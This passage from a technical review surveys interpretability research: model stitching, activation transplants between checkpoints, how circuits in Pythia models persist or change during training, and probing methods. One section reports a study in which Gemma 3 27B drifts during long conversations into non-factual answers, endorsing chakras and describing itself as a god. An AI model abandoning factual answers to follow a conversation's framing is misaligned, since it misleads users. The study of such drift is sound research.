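| Task loss matching | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 |

Task loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. When a layer is matched with itself, training starts from a map that changes nothing, so the stitched network is at first identical to the original. But training can find maps from other layers that score even higher.

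To test whether these maps produce normal activations, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish the activations that CIFAR-10 images normally cause there from those caused by unrelated images. With task loss matching, the detectors could separate the stitched activations from the normal ones in most cases, often perfectly, while accuracy stayed high. This happened even in some cases where the two layers were the same. The receiver's later layers can therefore classify images accurately from activations they don't normally receive, so high accuracy doesn't show that the map has reproduced the receiver's representation.

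### Maps that find their own solution

A map can also exploit information that neither network learned to use. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) added coloured pixels indicating the class to the images used to fit the map. Neither network had been trained on images with such pixels. When they shuffled the pixel patterns between classes, the stitched network agreed less often with the receiver, so the map had learned to use the pixels. This happened with both direct matching and task loss matching.

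A stitch can succeed between two networks that solve the task in different ways, even when each network uses only what it learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues, who credit this finding to a 2025 study by Smith and others, reproduced it with a sender that relied on such pixels and did little better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The sender's deep layers still stitched well into a receiver that had never seen the pixels. By those layers, both networks had presumably reduced the image to its class, so the map only had to translate one network's class labels into the other's.

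### Stricter versions of the test

One reply is to allow fewer maps. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that similarity is always relative to the maps a researcher allows, so two representations can differ if only rotations are permitted and be equivalent under more flexible maps. Researchers who claim that two components are interchangeable therefore have to state which maps they permit. For two checkpoints from one run, it makes sense to begin with no map, as Prakash and colleagues did, then try a rotation and a change of scale, and use a full affine map only if those fail. Each more flexible map removes a possible reason for the transplant to fail, but makes success less informative.

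Another is to use direct matching. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, whenever direct matching gave high accuracy, the stitched activations were close to normal according to the detectors. They also repeated Ding and colleagues' comparison of similarity scores with behaviour, using image networks. Over 12 tests, the rank correlation between direct matching's score and the differences in a probe's accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.98. For Procrustes distance, it ranged from no significant correlation to 0.99, so Ding and colleagues' good results with that measure don't carry over to every kind of network.

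Direct matching can still lose information without lowering accuracy. In the example, the best direct match for [a, b] is [a, 0], which classifies all four inputs correctly but is missing half the layer's variance. The missing variance shows up in the distance.

Researchers can also require stitching to work in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, if the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of their input, a perfect stitch shows only that the sender has all the receiver's information about the task, and the sender may have more. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch both ways and take the lower score. That rule would have excluded many of the matches between distant layers that Hernandez and colleagues found, since stitching an early layer into a much later one usually failed.

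The result of the two-way test still depends on the task. [a] and [a, b] are interchangeable for telling cats from dogs, but not for telling all four inputs apart. Almudévar and Ortega prove that a match on a detailed task guarantees a match on any coarser task that one can compute from it, but the converse doesn't hold. A researcher who wants to know whether a component has persisted should therefore choose a task that needs as much of the component's information as possible.

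Athanasiadis and colleagues' own remedy addresses the case where the two networks rely on different cues. For each training image, they use Nanda and colleagues' method to turn random noise into a partner that the sender represents almost identically to the image. They fit the map so that the stitched network responds to these partners as the receiver does, then test it on ordinary images. The map works on both if the receiver also responds to an image and its partner in the same way. If the receiver responds to the partner as it would to noise, the map learns that response and fails on the original image.

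With this method, the pixel-reliant sender's agreement with the receiver soon fell to chance, and the stitched network made much less use of pixels that neither network had seen before. But agreement also fell, though less sharply, when the two networks differed only in their seed, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score for such a pair. All the evidence comes from image classifiers.

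### A map with seven adjustable numbers

In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) transferred an intervention between video models using a map with seven adjustable numbers, whereas a full affine map between the models' 1,152-neuron layers would have about 1.3 million. They trained three models from different seeds on videos of a mass on a spring, in which red masses always oscillated slowly and blue ones quickly. Given the start of a video with a fast red mass, the models often followed the colour instead of the observed motion and continued the video with the mass moving slowly.

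An edit to the activations can correct this. The researcher runs the same video with the mass coloured blue, subtracts the red run's activations from the blue run's, and adds the difference to the red run. The recovery score, R, is the share of the gap in oscillation frequency between the two original runs that the edit closes:

R = (ω_edited − ω_red) / (ω_blue − ω_red)

The full edit brought R to between 0.75 and 1.25 in 92.4% of new cases, and an edit restricted to four directions did so in 87.8%. Wang and colleagues could also predict the four coordinates, z, from the mass's position and velocity at the last observed frame and the desired speed, without running the blue video.

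The map z_B = sQz_A carries an edit from model A to model B, where s is a single scale factor and Q is a rotation in four dimensions, which has six free angles. With s and Q fitted on separate videos, recovery was between 0.94 and 0.99 for all six ordered pairs of models. But without an edit, the models differed by up to 22 percentage points in how often they followed the observed motion. So the models seem to share a way of controlling the motion but use it to different degrees.

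A map this small can hardly create a new solution, so this result is better evidence of a match than most stitching results. However, Wang and colleagues had first selected the four directions separately in each model from edits that changed the motion, so they fitted more than seven numbers in all. The edits also turned the mass bluer, so the matched directions control the learned combination of speed and colour. Because these models were trained independently, the result doesn't show how well an edit transfers between checkpoints of the same run. The method would suit that comparison because it can distinguish a rotation of the four directions from a change in their effects.

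### Transplanting what fine-tuning changed

A transplant can also test an explanation of why a later checkpoint performs better. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with intervals of up to 95 months. The base model answered 36.3% correctly, and fine-tuning with LoRA raised this to 71.9%.

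Earlier research found that the model does such sums using Fourier features, which are planes in activation space where numbers lie around a circle. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a position. Fine-tuning made the circles the model uses more regular and left those with other periods almost unchanged. Todd and colleagues then trained another version solely to move its activations closer to ideal circles, with no feedback on its answers, and it reached 73.3%.

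Clearer circles do not seem to produce better answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced the base model's coordinates in these planes with those of a fine-tuned model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Replacing a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. Replacing the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the fine-tuned model's improvement.

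A second task, predicting where to break lines of text, gave a similar result. Fine-tuning on the task cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, and training only the internal geometry cut it to 7.3. Patching the corresponding coordinates from either version into the base model cut the error only to 12.9.

The success with 16 directions shows that the base model's remaining layers can use much of what fine-tuning changed. So incompatible later layers can't fully explain the near-failure with the Fourier planes. Some of the important changes must lie outside the planes, even in the version that Todd and colleagues trained only on the planes. Todd and colleagues chose the 16 directions for the size of the difference, so it is less clear what the directions represent. If they include the fine-tuned model's answer, this success is like the one with the Value Fetcher heads.

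### Changed component or changed reader

When a transplant fails, either the component or the part of the network that uses its output may have changed. Both can change without affecting what the network does, as rescaling a neuron in the two-neuron network showed. On the input (3, 1), the other neuron contributes 12 to the output of 20. Suppose the rescaled neuron's value grows from 1 to 4 between two checkpoints while its output weight shrinks from 8 to 2. Inserting the later value into the earlier network gives 12 + 4 × 8 = 44, and inserting the earlier value into the later network gives 12 + 1 × 2 = 14. The transplant fails in both directions, although the neuron fires on the same inputs and makes the same contribution to the output at both checkpoints.

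Here, the transplant works if the researcher divides the later value by 4 before inserting it. If a simple map like this works on new inputs, only the format has changed. If it doesn't, the researcher can transplant a larger part of the network. If the component fails when transplanted alone but works when transplanted with the layers that read it, those layers have probably changed.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used transplants to separate these two possibilities in language models. He asked base models, and the assistants developers made from them by post-training, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes on the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds of text, but the models often failed to do so in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In two models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage,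 the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example dialogues.

Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and the results suggested that the change came from the early layers. He then exchanged activations between the checkpoints at selected positions in the prompt. From the middle layers onwards, exchanging activations at positions after the text, such as those of the question, transferred the change, but exchanging those of the text itself didn't. This suggests that post-training mainly changed how the model uses the text's representation when it answers. Below the middle layers, the text's own activations also contributed in one of the two models, so the representation had changed somewhat too.

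Post-training improved answers in a second task, judging whether negated statements are true. By the middle layers, the improvement was again in the positions after the statement. At lower layers, the representation of the statement contributed to the improvement in all four models Laubrock traced, strongly in one. So whether post-training changes the component or the computation that uses it can depend on the model and the layer.

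A transplant can also fail because it is made at too late a layer. In Wang and colleagues' video models, edits to the observed frames changed the motion when made up to a certain layer, but had no effect soon after it. The signal for the correct motion was still measurable in the later layers, but the model had already copied the other motion into the frames it was generating. In a larger pretrained video model, this limit moved back and forth between nearby checkpoints. A transplant at a fixed layer could therefore work at one checkpoint and fail at the next even though the component was still there, so trying several layers is safer.

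### States the network never reaches by itself

A successful transplant can mislead because it combines activations that never occur together. Suppose two neurons, u and v, both have the value 1 at an early checkpoint and 3 at a later one, and a third neuron computes ReLU(v − u). The third neuron outputs 0 at both checkpoints. Transplanting only v from the later checkpoint into the earlier one raises that output to 2. If this happens to favour the right answer, the transplant appears to succeed, but only through a connection that was inactive at both checkpoints.

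The effect of an edit also depends on its strength. In one video model, Wang and colleagues amplified a single attention head's signal for the correct motion on 48 videos that the model had continued incorrectly. At eight times the normal strength, the model followed the observed motion in 56.3% of the videos. At 16 times, most of the videos showed motion at frequencies outside both of the ranges in the training data. The result at eight times shows that the later layers can respond to the signal, but it doesn't show that they respond at strengths the model produces by itself.

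Researchers can check for such effects by comparing the patched activations with normal ones, as Balogh and Jelasity did with their detectors. They should also compare activations in the layers after the patch, since in the example u and v each have a familiar value and only the third neuron's activation is new. Patching a random subspace, as Todd and colleagues did, shows whether any disturbance as large as the real patch would have the same effect, provided that the random change matches it in size. Transplants between neighbouring checkpoints can serve as the noise floor.

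## Circuits whose parts change while the computation stays

A transplant tests whether a component's output still works at another checkpoint. But training can move a step of a computation from one component to another, and a researcher who follows the old component would then conclude that the step had disappeared. To follow the step, the researcher has to identify components by their role in the circuit. A component's role is what information it receives, what it does with that information and which later components use the result. Two heads can have the same role even if they are in different layers.

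### Finding a circuit

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one of their four tasks, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured performance as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", where a logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token.

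They treated each model as a network of attention heads and MLP blocks, with a connection, or edge, from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is the smallest set of edges that is faithful, meaning it still produces the behaviour when all other edges are disrupted. To test faithfulness, they ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The circuit is faithful if the model still prefers "Mary".

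Tigges and colleagues estimated from gradients how much corrupting each edge would change the loss, because patching the edges one at a time would have taken too long for 154 checkpoints of each model. They then added edges in order of estimated importance until the circuit kept at least 80% of the model's performance. A circuit found this way may be incomplete, because the search can leave out a second mechanism for the same task if the first is enough to reach 80%.

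The components in these circuits kept changing after the models had learned the tasks. Circuits in larger models were more stable, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to refer back to a name changed considerably even late in training. Some of these changes may come from the search for the circuit, because when several edges matter about equally, a small change in their estimated importance can swap one for another.

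### Measuring one step by path patching

A list of edges doesn't show what each component contributes. Path patching measures how much one head, the sender, affects the output through particular later components, the receivers:

1. Run the original and the corrupted prompt, and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the corrupted prompt. Record the receivers' activations.
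3. Run the original prompt once more, insert those activations into the receivers, and measure how much Mary's lead over John changes.

Researchers start with the heads that affect the output directly, then look for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. Kevin Wang and colleagues first mapped the naming circuit this way, in GPT-2 Small. Tigges and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pythia and found a similar circuit with three steps.

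Induction heads and duplicate-token heads first detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then use this to steer later heads away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that has already appeared. Copy-suppression heads can have opposite effects on the task even though they perform the same operation, because they lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 Small but mostly that of the wrong name in Pythia.

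### Changing heads in Pythia-160M

Tigges and colleagues scored how strongly each head performed its operation at every checkpoint. In Pythia-160M, head L4·H6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The score is the share of names for which the head, if it attended only to that name, would put it among the five most likely next tokens. The score doesn't depend on where the head actually attends, so the drop shows a change in what the head outputs when it attends to a name.

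Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", changed in a similar way. They help with another of the four tasks, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The main successor head, L5·H9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as L11·H0 gained it. Performance on both tasks stayed about the same.

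To find out whether the model still used the same algorithm, Tigges and colleagues calculated three scores for the naming task. Each is the effect of the heads they could classify, as a percentage of the effect of all heads at that step:

| Step | Heads counted | What they affect |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads |
| Steer away from it | S-inhibition heads | Name-mover heads |
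| Produce the answer | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | The output |

Tigges and colleagues computed the scores for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. They started once all the types of head had appeared in the circuit, and from then on used every checkpoint of the smallest model and about a third of the checkpoints of the others. The scores for producing the answer were above 70%, and the other scores were generally above 50%. None of the scores changed sharply when individual heads lost or gained a function. The researchers conclude from this that the algorithm stayed the same while the heads that implemented it changed.

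### What the scores could have detected

Tigges and colleagues reclassified the heads at each checkpoint with the same tests, so replacing one name-mover head with another leaves the score unchanged. The score falls if heads that fail all the tests take over a step. For example, the model might start finding the name that occurs only once without first marking the repeated one. The name-mover heads would then get their information from heads that don't count as S-inhibition heads, and the second score would fall.

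But the algorithm could change in some ways without changing the scores. Suppose that name-mover heads account for 60% of the direct effect on the output, copy-suppression heads for 15% and unclassified heads for 25%, so the score for producing the answer is 75%. If the first two percentages are later swapped, the score is still 75%, although the model now gets the right answer mainly by suppressing "John" instead of copying "Mary". The score for the first step likewise combines induction heads with duplicate-token heads. Tigges and colleagues found duplicate-token heads in the circuits of the larger models but not in that of Pythia-160M, a difference the combined score doesn't show.

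Heads that do something else may also pass the test for S-inhibition heads. The test requires that removing a head's signal about position makes the name-mover heads attend less to "Mary" and more to "John". Since a head's attention over all positions adds up to 1, removing a signal that raises attention to "Mary" could have the same result as removing one that lowers attention to "John".

The test for the first step is even looser. A head qualifies if its induction or duplicate-token score is above average, and any model whose heads differ in these scores has some that qualify. Tigges and colleagues also checked the attention patterns by hand, but calculating the score for randomly chosen heads would show how much of the score comes from the low threshold.

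There is therefore good evidence that the same broad types of head kept performing most of the computation, but weaker evidence that they divided it in the same way. This evidence covers only the naming task. For the task with years, Tigges and colleagues observed one successor head weaken as another strengthened, but they didn't measure the steps of the algorithm across training.

### When other heads compensate

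When a head is removed from a trained model, later heads sometimes change their output and make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose head A adds 2 to Mary's lead, and head B adds 1.5 only when A is missing. Removing A lowers the lead by only 0.5, so A seems much less important than it is. Path patching avoids this when it measures a head's direct effect on the output, because it keeps all the other heads fixed.

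Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance stable when heads change during training, but they didn't test this. Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, with fixed weights, whereas L4·H6 lost its function as training changed the weights. The two could be connected if backup heads already exist when the main head loses its function. One could test this by ablating L4·H6 at a checkpoint shortly before 30 billion tokens. If the heads that move names later in training start doing so as soon as L4·H6 is ablated, the backup was already in place; otherwise, training must have built the replacement later.

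Redundancy can also make a group of heads seem to acquire a role it already had. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets. In a string such as "( [ ] (", the next closing bracket must be ")", because the last unclosed bracket is "(". They measured performance as the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of an incorrect one.

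At step 32,000, zeroing all eight first-layer heads together lowered this difference by 2.80. When Ji and colleagues zeroed the heads one at a time, the eight effects added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, zeroing them together lowered the difference by 1.56, and the separate effects added up to 1.33. Someone who zeroed only single heads would conclude that these heads became important late in training, although as a group they had mattered more at step 32,000. The model's performance was almost identical at the two checkpoints (3.55 and 3.54).

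However, the effect of removing the whole group depends on what replaces its output. In another batch of strings, setting the eight heads' outputs to zero lowered the difference by 1.78, but replacing them with the average for each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the damage therefore came from removing output that doesn't depend on which brackets are in the string. The heads are redundant in that the model can do without any one of them, but this doesn't show that they share a role specific to matching brackets.

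### Subject-verb agreement

Yao and colleagues studied how Pythia models choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". The main attention head changed, although most of the neurons persisted. They studied one run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds.

All the models learned the task early. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both the singular and the plural version of a phrase right. At step 512, every model scored below 2%. By step 2,000, after less than 2% of training, Pythia-1B scored 99.0% and the smaller models had a median score of 96.9%. At the end of training, these figures were slightly lower, at 94.8% and 91.7%. Pythia-1B's remaining errors all came from phrases in which the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject.

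The two tests that Yao and colleagues applied to neurons use scores that they also calculated for heads. Let G be the model's average preference for the correct verb after the original phrase, measured as the log-probability of that verb minus that of the other one. Let G_partner be the preference for the same verb after the partner phrase, where it is wrong, so this number should be negative. The scores are:

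necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_partner)

G_ablated is the preference after replacing the component's activation with its average, and G_swapped is the preference after replacing it with its activation on the partner phrase. A necessity of 100% means that ablation removes the whole preference. A sufficiency of 100% means that changing this one component has the same effect as changing the subject from singular to plural.

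At the end of Pythia-1B's training, G was 3.48 and G_partner was −3.48. Ablating head L13·H7 reduced the preference to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%. Swapping in the head's output from the partner phrase changed the preference to −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96, or 68%. This head therefore carries most of the information about the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

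It had almost no part in the task at step 2,000. The table shows the lower of the two scores for each of the three main heads, and the size of the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject that reached 50% on both:

| Step | L15·H7 | L15·H2 | L13·H7 | Neurons in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
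| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

The neuron counts are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only groups whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. Interpolation error may therefore explain a rise from 21 to 41, but the fall from 555 is far too large for that.

The group mostly shrank, and few new neurons joined it. Of the 83 neurons at step 5,000, 70 had been in the group at step 2,000, and all 21 neurons at step 18,000 had been in it at step 8,000.

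The smaller models followed the same pattern, except for two runs whose loss jumped during training. In the other eight runs, the group had between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000 and between 6 and 58 at the end. In one of the two disrupted runs, the final group contained none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000, although the model remained good at the task. This resembles the code model Wilam studied, whose neurons changed while the loss stayed flat. In the other disrupted run, only one of 35 neurons remained, and the model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it.

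The heads changed more often than the neurons did. In four of the ten smaller models, the leading head at step 2,000 still led at the end, but none of the ten had the same three leading heads at both points. In the other six models, the new leading head was in an earlier layer in three, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

### The same neurons on a different route

To find out how the neurons and heads were connected, Yao and colleagues took the 32 top-ranked neurons at each of three positions in the phrase: the subject, the preposition and the last word. To test whether a neuron acts through a particular later head, they replaced the neuron's activation with its activation from the partner phrase and measured the effect on the choice of verb. They then repeated the swap while holding fixed that head's input from the neuron's position. The part of the effect that disappears must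 pass through the head. For example, if a swap has a sufficiency of 4%, but only 1% with L13·H7's input fixed, then 3 percentage points pass through L13·H7.

In Pythia-1B, these neurons first acted mainly through L15·H7, then through both heads, and finally mostly through L13·H7. This shift could have happened without any change in the neurons' output. Both heads read the residual stream that the neurons write to, so it would be enough for L13·H7 to start using the information and for L15·H7 to stop. Neurons in layers 13 and 14 could not have made this shift, because L13·H7 reads the residual stream before they write to it.

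The source of the information changed too. L15·H7 read the subject's number almost entirely from the subject itself. L13·H7 increasingly also read it from the preposition, and by the end the preposition had about half as much effect as the subject. Some of the information about number therefore now goes from the subject to the preposition before reaching the position where the model predicts the verb.

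Whether the circuit stayed the same depends on the description. Most of the neurons needed at step 18,000 persisted to the end, but another head replaced the main one and reads partly from a different position. Every checkpoint from step 2,000 onwards fits a broader description, in which neurons register the subject's number and attention then carries it to the position before the verb.

### Three heads in the bracket circuit

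Ji and colleagues followed three heads in layer 7 of Pythia-1B on strings with two types of bracket, setting one head at a time to zero. The table shows how much this lowered the logit difference between the correct and incorrect closing brackets. A negative number means the model did better without the head.

| Head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
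| L7·H4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| L7·H5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |
| L7·H2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |

Ji and colleagues describe this as the redistribution of a computational role. L7·H4 helps first, L7·H5 and L7·H2 help from step 3,000, and only L7·H2 still helps at the end. But L7·H4's effect changes sign three times, which does not fit a gradual transfer well. Its effects are also small, so the sign changes are hard to interpret without knowing how much the effects vary between samples of strings.

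These numbers alone can't show that the three heads had the same role at different times. Ji and colleagues tested their account of the circuit by intervening on the last checkpoint, where they class all three as heads that read which type of bracket is needed. L7·H4 may have helped in some other way at step 1,000. To establish a handover, one would have to show that L7·H4 read the bracket type then, and that downstream components used its output in the same way as they later used L7·H2's.

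The bracket circuit also became smaller. Ji and colleagues ablated the model's components, then restored them one by one until the model regained 80% of its original performance. This took 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at the end of training. The groups of neurons for verb agreement shrank too, but Tigges and colleagues found no consistent trend in the number of heads and MLP blocks in their circuits.

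### Roles that any successor would fill

One objection to matching components by role is that a role can be described so broadly that some component always fills it. Yao and colleagues begin with the three things that any circuit for verb agreement must do: register the subject's number, carry it to the position before the verb, and favour the matching verb. Because only attention moves information between positions, any model that succeeds at the task must have at least one head that carries the number. If we already know that the model gets the verbs right, finding such heads at every checkpoint adds no information.

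The reply is that the description has to be specific enough for a model to fail it while still performing the task. Four descriptions of how Pythia-1B carries the number give different results:

| Description | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 | Could a model that succeeds at the task fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention carries the number to the position before the verb | True | True | No |
| Most of what the main head carries comes directly from the subject | True | True | Yes |
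| Almost all of it does | True | False | Yes |
| The main head is L15·H7 | True | False | Yes |

Only the second description is evidence of persistence. The first had to be true at both checkpoints, and the last two show that something changed. But anyone who has seen the results can find a description like the second by loosening the third until it fits. The researcher therefore has to choose the description, and the threshold at which it fails, before looking at the other checkpoints.

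Tigges and colleagues met part of this requirement. They worked out the naming algorithm at the last checkpoint, then applied fixed thresholds to the earlier ones. Their scores could have fallen if unclassified heads had performed most of the computation. But they started scoring only once all the types of head were present, so the result concerns whether the algorithm persisted after it formed and doesn't rule out a different algorithm before that.

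Yao and colleagues used the same neuron ranking and 50% threshold in every run. In two disrupted runs, almost none of the earlier neurons remained, so this criterion does not guarantee high overlap. The high overlap in the other runs is therefore a real finding about those models.

Researchers can also test a similarity measure on circuits they know to be different. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, did this for small one-layer transformers that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing by 59. These networks represent numbers with repeating patterns, and Truong compared networks by how strongly each frequency appeared in those representations. For multiplication, the patterns repeat only if the numbers are listed as successive powers of a suitable number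 instead of in their usual order. Truong constructed two artificial multiplication circuits with different frequencies. Their similarity was 0.9998 with the numbers in their usual order, so the measure didn't distinguish them, but it was 0 when the numbers were ordered as successive powers.

With the corrected measure, no two of the 32 networks trained on each task had a similarity of 0.9 or more, and the average similarity was about 0.2. A single network's frequencies also kept changing for hundreds or thousands of training steps after it had learned to solve new problems. Truong's measure uses only the representations of the input numbers, so it can't show whether the later steps of the computation also changed. Two networks that combine repeating patterns in the same way but use different frequencies have the same algorithm if the description leaves the frequencies open, but different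 circuits if it specifies them.

The scores for the naming circuit need a similar check. One could train a small transformer to find the right name with a different algorithm, confirm by intervention that it uses that algorithm, and then calculate the three scores for it. If its scores also stayed above 50%, the high scores in Pythia would be poor evidence that Pythia's algorithm had persisted.

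## The same component on different inputs

Within one checkpoint, a component is the same unit on every input, but what it does can differ from one input to another. When researchers say that a component works the same way on two kinds of input, they may mean that it responds to the same property in both, that its activation has the same effect on the output, or that the model relies on the same set of components. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the others are false.

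In the original two-neuron network, what a neuron seems to measure can depend on the inputs tested. The neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂). If a researcher tests only positive values of x₁ and keeps x₂ at 0, both neurons equal x₁, so both seem to measure x₁. If x₁ instead stays at 3 while x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the first neuron rises from 3 to 4 and seems to detect x₂, while the second falls from 3 to 1 and seems to detect the absence of x₂.

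*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in a real language model. On one dataset, neuron 221 seemed to encode song titles, or perhaps the unusual sentence structure they appeared in, but this pattern disappeared on other datasets. The paper distinguishes directions that match a concept only within one dataset from global directions that match it everywhere, and recommends testing every label on several datasets.

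One such test is to train a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) did this for eight emotions in six models, using 80 texts that name the emotion and 96 vignettes that only describe a situation, such as a table set for two beside an urn. Probes trained on texts that name the emotion scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on other vignettes scored 0.93 to 0.99. The models therefore represent emotions in partly the same way in both kinds of text, but the probes trained on texts that name the emotion had also learned to rely on emotion words.

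### Directions that flip during a conversation

A direction can even reverse within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this with Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. They asked it yes/no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activations on the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and summarised its performance with a margin:

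margin = Σ_q [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. Adding the same vector to all the activations shifts both scores equally and leaves the margin unchanged, so a negative margin means the direction now ranks the answers in the wrong order.

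This happened after Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to find the factual answer in either case.

The new probe also reversed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. A rotation of the whole layer can't explain this, because it would have affected the general questions too.

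The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The share of answers that Lampinen and colleagues counted as factual fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin moved back and forth as it switched sides. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, and a smaller Gemma model with 4 billion weights hardly changed.

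The direction may have changed its meaning, or it may always have meant something like "true according to the current speaker", which matches the facts when there is no conversation. On the second reading, the direction responds to the same property throughout and only the researchers' label was wrong. The argument experiment fits this reading better, and Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation. But they tested few conversations and didn't show that the model uses this direction to choose its answers.

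### Patching part of a layer

A component can respond to the same property on every input but have different effects. The neuron in the previous example computes ReLU(v − u), so raising v from 1 to 2 raises its output by 1 when u is 0 but doesn't change it when u is 5. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation.

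To test the effect of a direction v of length 1, researchers often patch only the part of the activations that lies along it, from a source input into a target input:

h_patched = h_target + v (v · (h_source − h_target))

Like a transplant between checkpoints, patching from one input into another can produce an effect through a route that the network never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a network with three hidden units. In one such network, an input x gives the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it always equals x. The table shows the result of patching from the source input 5 into the target input 1.

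| What we patch | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Only unit 3 normally carries x to the output. Unit 1 also contains x, but nothing uses it, and unit 2 is dormant (0 on every input). Patching along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 still seems to work perfectly, because the difference in unit 1 between the two inputs pushes unit 2 to a value it never has by itself.

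Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and patch again. In this example, only unit 2 remains, and patching it has no effect. The second is to compare how much each part of the direction varies across ordinary inputs, which would show that unit 2 never varies.

Directions trained to have a large effect are especially prone to such errors. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction that, when patched, best makes the model give the source's answer. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, patching a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state there, even though the whole state includes that direction.

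The effects of perpendicular parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts' combined effect is negative. In the three-unit network, patching the whole layer raises the output by 4. Patching unit 3 or the mixed direction alone also raises it by 4, so patching the remaining direction, (0.71, −0.71, 0), must lower it by 4.

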